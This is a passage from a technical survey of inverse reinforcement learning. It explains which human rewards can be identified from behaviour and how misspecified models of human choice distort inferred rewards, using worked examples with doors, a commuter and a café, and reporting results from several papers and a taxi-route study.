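| Robot takes her literally | 80% | 80% |

The 60 percent arises because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot misreads them. This agrees with the ranking above. In this example, expecting teaching does better on average only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care more about who can correct the robot. A robot that expects teaching lets anyone who knows the signals get either shape, while the literal robot never lets a person get the wide one. Their argument is therefore strongest where people have time to learn how the robot reads them.

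### Learning without a model of the person

Another response is to drop the fixed model of the person and let both sides learn from repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round the person has a preference that only she sees. She acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Her actions have no agreed meaning at the start, so the pair has to develop a code while also earning reward.

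If she and the assistant could plan together, they would choose one response by the assistant for each of her actions, and she would then pick the action that led to the best outcome that day. Each added pair of action and response helps less the more pairs she already has to choose from. Efficient algorithms for problems with this property can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in their game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

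The person and the assistant do not plan together, however, so they have different roles. She computes a good joint plan and changes it rarely, so the assistant has time to learn what her actions mean. The assistant uses a standard learning method that adapts quickly when her plan changes. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63 percent target shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to the assistant's policies, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/2), and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

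These guarantees need no β or theory of mistakes, but they require the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and to have preferences that don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, although it never learns what the reward would have been if it had acted differently. The commuter, for example, would have to give her car an accurate rating after every trip.

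## Proofs about which rewards can be recovered when the model is true

Few people rate every trip they take, so an observer usually has only their behaviour to go on. To find the most that behaviour could reveal, researchers assume that a person follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly, and that the observer watches her for ever and knows the dynamics, γ and β. The observer then knows the probability of every action in every state she can reach. If something about her reward stays hidden even then, it can't be learned from any real record from the same environment.

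### What action probabilities reveal

Taking logarithms in the model's formula gives

(1/β) log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The observer knows the left side. Two actions in the same state share the same V(s), so the observer can work out the difference between their soft values from their log probabilities, but not the values themselves. In the two-door example, door A leads to one exit worth 1 and door B leads to five exits worth 0. At β = 1 the person takes door A 35 percent of the time, which gives log odds of −0.61, so door A's soft value is 0.61 lower than door B's. The actual values are 1 and 1.61, but 11 and 11.61 would produce the same behaviour.

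Cao and colleagues derived a formula for every reward that fits. Choose any number v(s) for each state and set

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With this reward, the model reproduces the person's policy exactly, and v is the soft value. No other rewards fit. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they give only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

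*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the next state as well, and proves that the policy then fixes the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). When γ = 1, for example, a person who gained 10 on entering a room and lost 10 on leaving it would act as before. The other is redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. The commuter's drive to the bridge has a reward of −1 (ten minutes at −0.1 each). She would choose the same road if she gained 4 on finding the bridge down and lost 6 on finding it up, because the two are equally likely and the average is still −1. If the observer doesn't know β, the scale of the reward is unknown too.

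A perfect planner's choices reveal less about her rewards than the choices of someone who follows the maximum causal entropy model. The perfect planner takes door A every time, whether its exit is worth 1 or 1,000, and Skalse and colleagues proved that the rewards of inferior actions can then vary freely as long as those actions stay inferior. In the maximum causal entropy model, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. A reward of zero everywhere fits any optimal behaviour, but under this model it predicts that the person takes door A 17 percent of the time, so the observed 35 percent rules it out. The person also eventually visits every state she can reach, including those a perfect planner avoids. All this extra information depends on her mistakes following the model's formula exactly.

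The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that redistribution, like shaping, does not change the ranking of policies in that environment, so any reward that fits the behaviour gives the same ranking as the true reward.

### A reward that fits any behaviour

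Setting v(s) = 0 in every state gives the simplest reward that fits, r = (1/β) log π. To check it, put it into the recursion. If every later state has a soft value of 0, then Q equals r, and

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(log π(a | s)) = (1/β) log 1 = 0

The soft value is 0 here too, and the predicted policy is π.

This calculation works for any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the person doesn't follow the model. If a Boltzmann-rational person takes door A 73 percent of the time, the log of her policy is a reward that fits her behaviour perfectly, and the same is true for someone who picks doors out of habit. So if the observer puts no restrictions on the reward, behaviour in one environment cannot refute the maximum causal entropy model. The person's choices might depend on something outside the state, such as which door she took yesterday, but adding yesterday's door to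 the state makes the model fit again.

A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model describes how she chooses. Such evidence requires restrictions on the reward or data from a second environment.

### Swapping the rooms

Under the log-policy reward, every room has a soft value of 0, so the person has no reason to look ahead. This reward represents her actual expectations about what is behind the doors as a like or dislike of the doors themselves. The difference shows when someone swaps the rooms, so that door A leads to the five exits and door B to the single good one.

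| | True reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking door A | 0 | −1.04 |
| Taking door B | 0 | −0.43 |
| The single exit | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the five exits | 0 | −1.61 |
| Predicted share for door A before the swap | 35% | 35% |
| Predicted share for door A after the swap | 65% | 35% |

Before the swap, the two rewards differ by 2.04 on every complete path, so they predict the same behaviour. Afterwards, they differ by 2.65 on paths through door A and by 1.43 on paths through door B. She follows the rooms and now takes door A 65 percent of the time, while the log-policy reward still predicts 35 percent.

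Potential shaping alone would not have caused this error. If the observer had attached the −1.04 to entering the room with one exit, whichever door led there, it would have moved with the room and the prediction would have been right. The error comes from attaching to an action a number that belongs to its outcome, which is a case of redistribution. (Shaping does cause errors if γ changes, because its terms then no longer cancel.)

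Redistribution can cause much larger forecasting errors when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the city changes the bridge's schedule so that it is down on 80 percent of mornings. The commuter knows this and now takes the river road on 69 percent of mornings. If the observer had chosen a gain of 4 for a lowered bridge and a loss of 6 for a raised one, the forecast would be 98 percent. With those two values swapped, it would be 10 percent. All three rewards fit the old record perfectly. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, wherever the dynamics change, one can choose any average reward for the affected actions and find a reward that produces it and still fits the old behaviour. They note that this depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If it can't, only the n values v(s) remain unknown, but those were enough to produce the error with the doors.

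### Knowing something about the reward beforehand

One remedy is an anchor, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Rearranging the formula for that action, a₀, gives

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′)

This gives one equation for each unknown, and the equations have exactly one solution if γ is below 1. Once v is known, all the other rewards can be calculated. For the doors, it is enough to know the reward for taking door A and for one exit in each room.

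The anchors have to be correct, however. Suppose the observer sets all three to 0 when the single exit is really worth 1. The formula then gives door B a reward of −1, as if she disliked it, and the forecast is that she will take door A 93 percent of the time after the swap. The true figure is 65 percent, so this forecast is too high by about as much as the log-policy forecast is too low.

Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The doors then have no rewards of their own, so her preference between them must come from the rooms. Room A's soft value is 0.61 lower than room B's, but the choice among five exits accounts for 1.61 of room B's value, so being in room A must be worth 1 more than being in room B. This gives the correct forecast of 65 percent. Cao and colleagues worked out when this method recovers the whole reward up to a constant. If every action has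 only one possible outcome, a chain of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Their result clarified a condition in the original paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that was too weak on some readings.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also makes the model testable in a single environment. If two corridors each offer a choice between the same two rooms, the odds of choosing one room over the other must be the same in both corridors. When a person's odds differ between the corridors, no reward of this kind can explain their choices under the model.

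A deadline can help even when rewards depend on actions. If the building closes as soon as the person has picked a door, the rooms no longer matter, so she takes each door half the time and reveals that she has no preference between the doors themselves. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this kind of comparison can recover a reward that stays constant over time if the outcome of each action is certain. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes and to any known reward at the deadline. The person must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, which rules out environments like a chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square. There, a bonus on white squares and a matching penalty on black ones would never affect her choices. When outcomes are uncertain, the reward can be recovered if each state also has at least as many sufficiently different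 actions as possible next states.

Observers can also assume that the reward has a simple form, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by assuming sparsity and low rank. Alternatively, they can ask the person to compare short pieces of behaviour, including single steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that her answers reveal the reward of every possible transition if they follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. Error-free answers would reveal less, because they show only which piece is better, not by how much.

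### Watching in two environments

If the observer cannot assume anything about the reward, a second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer watches the person before and after the rooms are swapped, and the log odds of her choosing door A change from −0.61 to +0.61. The effect of the rooms cancels when the two log odds are added, and the sum is zero, so she likes the doors equally. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of the doors, and half the difference shows that the five-exit room's soft value is 0.61 higher.

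In general, both policies must give the same reward when put into Cao and colleagues' formula. Setting the two versions equal gives

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β) [ log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s) ]

for every state and action. There are nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which changes no choice in a process that never ends. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. The matrix of coefficients on the left must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. Random environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed in all 100 trials. So did two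 versions of a 100-square grid, in which a random slip replaced the person's move 20 or 40 percent of the time.

A difference in patience can help recover the reward, as a difference in dynamics can. Someone with the same reward who discounted the rooms by half would take door A 42 percent of the time instead of 35, and from that change we can infer how much of the preference comes from the rooms. In a simulation with 10 states, Cao and colleagues searched for a reward from six random starting points. Using only one policy, at γ = 0.95, they reproduced the behaviour in every search but never found the true reward. When they added a second policy, at γ = 0.25, all six searches came close to the true reward, up to a constant.

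Such data is hard to find because the observer has to know that two people share a reward and differ only in patience, which their behaviour alone cannot establish. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time, which requires her reward to stay the same throughout.

Some rewards cannot be recovered however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. If the commuter enjoys sunny days, the sun adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never affects which road she takes. Her enjoyment would affect her choices only if she could change the weather she experiences, for example by moving to a sunnier city.

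### Demonstrators of differing skill

Watching several people who share a reward but differ in skill does not reduce the ambiguity if they all follow the maximum causal entropy model in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues' result holds for every β with the same two changes to the reward, shaping and redistribution, so a reward that differs from the true one only by these changes predicts every person's behaviour correctly.

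*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* has the more modest aim of finding rewards under which the ideal policy is optimal. Its proofs assume that the stated limits on how far each demonstrator falls short are true. The result is good if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behaviour and has a low average limit. It can also be good when no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided that under every seriously wrong reward at least one of them would fall short by more than their limit. A reward that is equal everywhere always satisfies the limits, so the method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad.

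The paper proves that the maximum causal entropy baseline with a fixed β for each person can fail, using a single choice between two actions. Suppose one person takes the better action 99 percent of the time and four others always take the worse one. The better action then makes up only about 20 percent of the choices, so with β = 1 for everyone, the baseline ranks it as worse. If the four are given a lower β, the baseline still fails once there are enough people like them. The feasible-set method can give the four a limit so loose that their choices rule out no rewards, and it then relies on the first person's choices. The example doesn't contradict the results above, because someone who always takes the worse action does not follow the model at any positive β.

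Another simulation had people cross a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each person knowing only one. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the gap between the ideal policy and the best one under the inferred reward fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with the baseline. In a similar test with a language model, each demonstrator could use one of five arithmetic tools. The feasible-set method scored the correct answer above a near miss 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the baseline.

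### Predictions that need less than the full reward

Many forecasts are correct even with the wrong reward. If someone locks three of the five exits in the original building, the model predicts that the person takes door A 58 percent of the time under both the true reward and the log-policy reward. Locking exits changes what she can do but not where her remaining actions lead, so the two rewards still differ by the same amount on every path. The same reasoning applies to a motorway toll if the observer knows how much the toll matters to her in units of reward. An observer who has watched only one environment can therefore predict the effects of closures and charges, but not of changes to where actions lead or to how the person discounts the future.

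Observing behaviour in several environments makes more predictions reliable. Rolland and colleagues proved that observations from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching someone in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In one of their tests, a simulated person crossed a grid while a random wind pushed her. The wind changes on its own, so nobody can recover the full reward. But after watching four people under different wind patterns, the observer could predict behaviour under any other pattern.

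The other example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The observer saw the firm under two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04. The equations had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full recovery, but the observer could still predict the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the equations determined all three weights exactly.

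Observing behaviour at two levels of patience can be enough to predict it at any other level. This holds, for example, in an environment with an action that leaves the state unchanged, such as waiting.

Observers can check these conditions before they watch anyone, because they depend only on the dynamics and the discount factors. When the observer has to estimate the dynamics, a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix and so the result of the check. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the equations to be independent by a margin that grows in proportion to that error and to the square root of the number of actions.

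## Proofs about what happens when the model is false

Those results all assume that the person follows the observer's model exactly. Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever have a model that accurate, because human behaviour is too complex. They cite a 2021 study that found detectable differences between data from people and data generated by the standard models. The practical question is therefore how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

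### When an inferred reward is good enough

In 2023 Skalse and Abate posed this question in terms of two behavioural models. The person follows a model g, so someone with reward R* acts according to the policy g(R*). The observer assumes a model f, watches for ever, and settles on a reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R*)

The previous section covers the case where f and g are the same. If they differ, the observer's model is misspecified, and R_h may differ from R* in ways that matter.

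Their strict standard requires the inferred reward R_h to rank all policies in the same order as the person's true reward R*. They proved that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and multiplication by a positive number. A looser standard requires only that R_h and R* have the same best policies. An observer who meets only the looser standard knows what the commuter would do if she never made mistakes, but may not know which of two inferior routes she prefers.

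### Errors that do no harm

By the strict standard, the maximum causal entropy model is robust to a wrong β and to no other error. If R_h ranks policies in the same order as R*, then R_h is a shaped, redistributed and rescaled version of R*. The person therefore acts as the observer's model predicts for R_h. Shaping and redistribution don't change the model's predictions, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. So the person must be following the same model with a different β.

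For example, if the commuter has a weight of −0.1 per minute and β = 1, but the observer assumes β = 2, the observer infers a weight of −0.05, which ranks all policies in the same order. The proof also allows β to depend on the person's reward, so she may choose more carefully under one reward than under another. But β has to be the same in every state, so the guarantee no longer holds if she is alert at home and distracted at the bridge.

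The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the same error by the strict standard, but far more by the looser one. An observer who assumes this model will correctly identify the best policies for anyone who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often, because the observer treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. Suppose someone has routes of 20, 25 and 60 minutes, and takes them on 90, 5 and 5 percent of days. The observer correctly infers that the 20-minute route is best, but wrongly infers that the other two are equally good, which would matter if the 20-minute route closed.

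People who follow the maximum causal entropy model do not belong to this large class, because they may take an inferior action most of the time. As in the two-door example, this can make the best exit look like the worst to a Boltzmann-rational observer.

The opposite mistake can be just as bad. Suppose the exit behind door A is worth −1 and the five exits behind door B are each worth 0. A Boltzmann-rational person takes door A 27 percent of the time. An observer who assumes the maximum causal entropy model expects door B to be more attractive because it has five exits, and so infers from her choices that door A's exit is worth ln 5 − 1 = 0.61. The observer would then send her through door A, even though its exit is worse than those behind door B.

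The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard. Overall, Skalse and Abate ranked the maximum causal entropy model as more robust than perfect choice but less robust than the Boltzmann-rational model.

These two formulas are probably not the only ones that tolerate a wrong β. In a longer article from 2024, Skalse and Abate considered any model in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. If such a model ignored the scale of the reward, one could shrink any reward towards zero without changing the behaviour, so the model would predict the same behaviour for every reward as for a reward of zero. A useful model of this kind must therefore respond to scale. If it also identifies the ranking when it is correct, it will tolerate some error that only rescales the reward, as a wrong β does.

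### A distance between rewards

By these standards, a reward either passes or fails, so a tiny error counts the same as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that if the observer's discount factor or dynamics were only slightly wrong, the inferred ranking would presumably be similar to the true one. To check this, they needed to measure how far apart two rewards are.

In 2024 Skalse and Abate used the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues had recently introduced. It takes three steps:

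1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one by shaping and redistribution, take the smallest, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the commuter makes a single choice between routes of 20, 25 and 30 minutes. Subtracting the average reward leaves 5, 0 and −5, which become 0.71, 0 and −0.71 after scaling. An observer who swaps the rewards of the two slower routes gets 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The distance is then 0.5, even though the observer is right about the fastest route.

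The practical concern is how much someone loses by acting on the wrong reward. When the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies, but when it is large, some such switch loses a lot. Any other measure with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

A reward of zero everywhere is at distance 0.5 from every reward under which some policies are better than others. An observer can therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by guessing zero reward, without seeing any behaviour.

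### A slightly wrong discount factor

The 2024 results contradict the guess from 2023. If the observer's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. This holds for the maximum causal entropy model, the Boltzmann-rational model, perfect choice and any other model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The only exception is an environment in which actions do not affect what happens next.

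Skalse and Abate explain the result with an example in which a person can travel from one place to another either directly or through a third. For the commuter, the trip is from home to work, and the third place is a café. Driving straight to work and driving to the café each give her a reward of 0. Driving from the café to work gives her 1, because she has her coffee. She discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9, so stopping at the café is worth 0.9 more than driving straight to work. With β = 1, she stops on 71 percent of mornings.

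The observer sees this percentage but assumes γ = 0.95, and knows that the direct drive is worth 0. Let a be the inferred reward for driving to the café, and b the inferred reward for driving on from there. They have to satisfy

a + 0.95b = 0.9

One solution is a = 0 and b = 0.947, which is nearly right. But the equation still holds if the observer adds 0.95x to a and subtracts x from b, for any number x. This change is potential shaping. With x = −20, for example, a is −19 and b is 20.95.

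Suppose a car acts on that reward using the commuter's real discount factor. Stopping at the café is worth −19 + 0.9 × 20.95 = −0.15, so the car always drives straight to work. In general, the change adds (0.95 − 0.9)x to the value of stopping, when it should add nothing. Because x can be arbitrarily large, this error can outweigh everything else in the reward.

Comparing the two rewards at the observer's discount factor doesn't help. The commuter might gain 18 on the way to the café and lose 19 on the way from it. At γ = 0.9 this makes stopping worth 18 − 17.1 = 0.9, so she would behave as before. But at γ = 0.95 stopping is worth −0.05, while the observer still infers that it is worth 0.9.

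With a closer guess at the discount factor, reversing the preference takes more extreme rewards, but it is still possible. If the observer assumed γ = 0.901, x would have to be about −900. The theorem covers this case because it sets no limit on the size of rewards. How worrying this is depends on which reward the observer picks from those that fit. An observer who chose a = 0 would be off by only 5 percent.

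Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the person's true reward is not among them. But the rewards that cause the problem can be plausible. For example, someone who enjoys a party and suffers the next morning has a large early gain and a large later loss.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

An observer who estimates the dynamics from data will always get them slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible in this case either, even if the error affects only one action in one state. This time the cause is redistribution over next states.

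Suppose the observer thinks the drawbridge is down on 51 percent of mornings, when the true figure is 50 percent. The observer could add to the inferred reward a gain of 49 for finding the bridge down and a loss of 51 for finding it up. By the observer's estimate these average 0.51 × 49 − 0.49 × 51 = 0, so they don't change the predicted behaviour. On the real bridge they average −1, which for this commuter is as bad as ten extra minutes of driving. Her preference for the river road over the motorway was worth 0.49, so the motorway is now the better route under the inferred reward.

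In another of their examples, the ranking is completely reversed. A person walks on a slippery grid. When she steps right, she is equally likely to land one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves have the same rewards with the signs reversed, she behaves identically under both. But on firm ground, where every step goes straight, the first reward would make her walk right and the second would make her walk left.

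An observer who knew that the reward doesn't depend on where an action leads could rule out these examples, but would still need the dynamics to turn the unknown soft values into rewards. Skalse and Abate point to a 2021 algorithm by Luca Viano and colleagues that is designed to reduce the harm from wrong dynamics.

### Small changes in behaviour

Even an observer with the right dynamics and discount factor may get the policy slightly wrong, either because the record is short or because the person departs a little from the model. Skalse and Abate proved that the observer's inference is robust to small errors in the policy only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. No continuous model meets this condition, because however small the error, some pair of opposite rewards leads to policies that differ by less than that error.

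For example, suppose a person is almost indifferent between tea and coffee. If tea is worth 0.004 more to her and β = 1, she chooses it 50.1 percent of the time. If she preferred coffee by the same amount, she would choose tea 49.9 percent of the time. The two policies are almost identical, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum, because it ignores how strong a preference is.

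Giving this person the wrong drink would do her little harm. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate concede that the problem they prove arises only for rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely. However, what counts as close to zero depends on β. Someone who cares a lot about the outcome but chooses almost at random, like someone learning to drive, produces the same even split as someone who hardly cares.

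Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward does not exclude weak preferences, because shaping can make the numbers larger without making the person care more. With γ = 0.9, for example, she could gain 900 on entering the café and lose 1,000 on leaving without behaving any differently. A minimum on the size of the smallest equivalent reward, the one used in the first step of the STARC distance, would exclude their counterexamples, because that size measures how much her choices matter to her.

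### A bound under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked a similar question and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of known features. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one.

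Their first theorem covers decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any finite record of actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred parameters are off by more than half the largest possible error. The person constructed in the proof is strongly drawn to the exact actions in the record, but not to nearby ones. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the only recorded action is 1, an observer who doesn't know about this quirk infers that she prefers high numbers.

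Because the interval is so narrow, the quirk hardly affects her policy and she rarely picks a number inside it. A typical record of her behaviour would therefore not mislead the observer. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee, but it requires strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. On average over records, the error then satisfies

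‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (divergence of the model from the person)

An observer with unlimited data picks the θ that makes the behaviour most probable. The true θ fits worse than this by at most the model's divergence, because no forecast can fit better on average than the true probabilities. The curvature means that moving a distance d away from the inferred θ worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. So if the divergence is small, the true θ must be close to the inferred one.

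Consider a choice between two actions, where θ is the advantage of the first over the second. If θ lies between −3 and 3, the curvature under the logit formula is at least 0.045. Suppose θ is really 1, but the person takes the better action 79 percent of the time instead of the 73 percent given by the formula. The divergence is about 0.009, and the theorem limits the error in θ to 0.64. The observer infers 1.32, an error of 0.32. The guarantee is weaker when the person might have very strong preferences. If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the curvature could be as low as 0.0066, and the limit would rise to about 1.7.

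Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Both bounds grow in proportion to the error, but they are loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors near 0.9, the divergence is at most about 400 times the error in the discount factor. Assigning each action a probability of one half never gives a divergence above 0.69, so the bound is informative only if the discount factor is wrong by less than about 0.002.

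Strong log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid in which the appeal of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person goes up equally often at θ = 1 and θ = 9, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell the two values apart.

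The argument above needs only a weaker condition, that the average log probability of the whole record curves downwards. For the maximum causal entropy model with known features and the right dynamics, that average never curves upwards, so the search for the weights has no false optimum. It curves downwards by some minimum amount if the weights are limited in size and every change in them would change the person's behaviour. A commuter's choices after going up would also help, since they show which of the two attractions she was heading for.

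### Why the two sets of proofs disagree

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward. By this measure, multiplying a reward by 100 changes it a lot, even though it still ranks policies in the same order. A tiny reward and its negative count as close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

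Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They set aside the problem of several rewards fitting equally well because they regard it as separate from their question, and they mention that better measures of reward similarity exist. They also warn that someone who relies on their guarantee where its conditions fail might unknowingly get a catastrophically bad reward. They compare parameters because the reward may later be used in an unknown environment, and in some environments a small difference in parameters can cause a large loss.

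The café example shows how both sets of results can be true. In the situation that Hong and colleagues study, the observer already knows that the drive to the café is worth 0, so only one reward fits, and an error of 0.05 in the discount factor changes it from 1 to 0.947. In the situation in Skalse and Abate's theorems, the observer knows nothing about either part of the drive, so infinitely many rewards fit and some reverse the commuter's preference.

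A few well-chosen features can therefore protect an observer from the worst results, whereas a neural network that can represent almost any reward doesn't do so by itself. But if the features leave out something the person cares about, the problem returns in another form, because the observer cannot then infer her true reward.

Skalse and Abate's standard is also deliberately strict, because a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the observer would do well for almost every other reward. They suggest a weaker version in which the guarantee need only hold for a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. If the true reward belongs to that set with 95 percent probability, and the observer always picks a reward from it when one fits, the inferred reward is good enough at least 95 percent of the time. Their negative theorems don't show how often a typical observer would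 go wrong. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, mostly on simulated people, the inferred reward improved as the model did.

### Options the person did not consider

An observer can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person is choosing from. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this error and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that its consequences can be catastrophic.

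An observer who is wrong about which options a person knows can infer the opposite of her true preference. Suppose there are routes to work of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, but the commuter has never heard of the shortest one. With her usual weight of −0.1 per minute, she takes the 30-minute route on 73 percent of days and the 40-minute route on the rest, so her trips average 32.7 minutes. Choosing at random among all three routes would give an average of 30 minutes. An observer who assumes the commuter knows all three therefore fits a weight of about +0.04 per minute, which implies that she prefers longer trips.

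It would not help to assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, because that assumption is robust only for people who take the best action most often, and she never takes it. The reverse mistake, where the observer doesn't know about a route that she uses, does less damage in a single choice. If the observer ignores the days when she takes that route, the odds between the other routes stay the same under Luce's axiom.

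### Learning the behavioural model as well

Since every fixed model is wrong, an obvious idea is to learn the model from the person's behaviour along with the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this idea in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The difficulty is that behaviour depends on both unknowns together:

behaviour = model(reward)

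A change in the model of how people choose can offset any change in the reward. Suppose the commuter nearly always turns off at a raised bridge. She may want to save time and be good at it, want to waste time and be bad at it, or want nothing and turn off out of habit. All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing her on more mornings won't show which is right.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well doesn't solve the problem. When an observer learns both what a person wants and how she chooses from one stream of data, and prefers the pair that is simplest overall, degenerate solutions always remain. For example, reversing both halves of "she picks what is best for her and wants to save time" gives "she picks what is worst for her and wants to waste time", which is hardly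 longer. The explanation from habit may even be shorter, since it leaves out what she wants.

The proof applies to an observer with one source of data and no guide except simplicity. An observer who assumes that people usually do what is good for them can reject the explanation that the commuter wants to waste time. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from outside the data, and it doesn't show which of her actions are mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* makes another assumption of this kind by limiting each demonstrator's shortfall.

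Skalse and Abate suggest combining recorded behaviour with other sources of information and examining the learned reward before using it. An observer might also learn the model and the reward in separate steps, although Rohin Shah and colleagues met practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019. For instance, someone could pay the commuter for a month to reach work as early as possible, and count how often she still waits at a raised bridge. Her goal is known during that month, so the observer could work out how often she makes mistakes and use that rate to interpret her ordinary mornings, provided that being paid doesn't make her more careful.

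## Tests on records of human behaviour

To test how closely people follow the model, researchers have recorded them driving, walking, pointing and reaching, fitted some version of the model to part of the record, and tried to predict the rest.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 path formula on GPS records of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. They dropped trips that were very short, noisy or full of loops, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the other 7,403. Each method predicted the route of a trip from only its start and end. The features were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

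| Method | Average share of distance matched | Routes matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (assumes optimal choice) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann-rational, best route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Later surveys quote a figure of nearly 80 percent for this study, which is the average share of a route's distance that the model matched. The model matched at least 90 percent of the distance on only 53 percent of routes.

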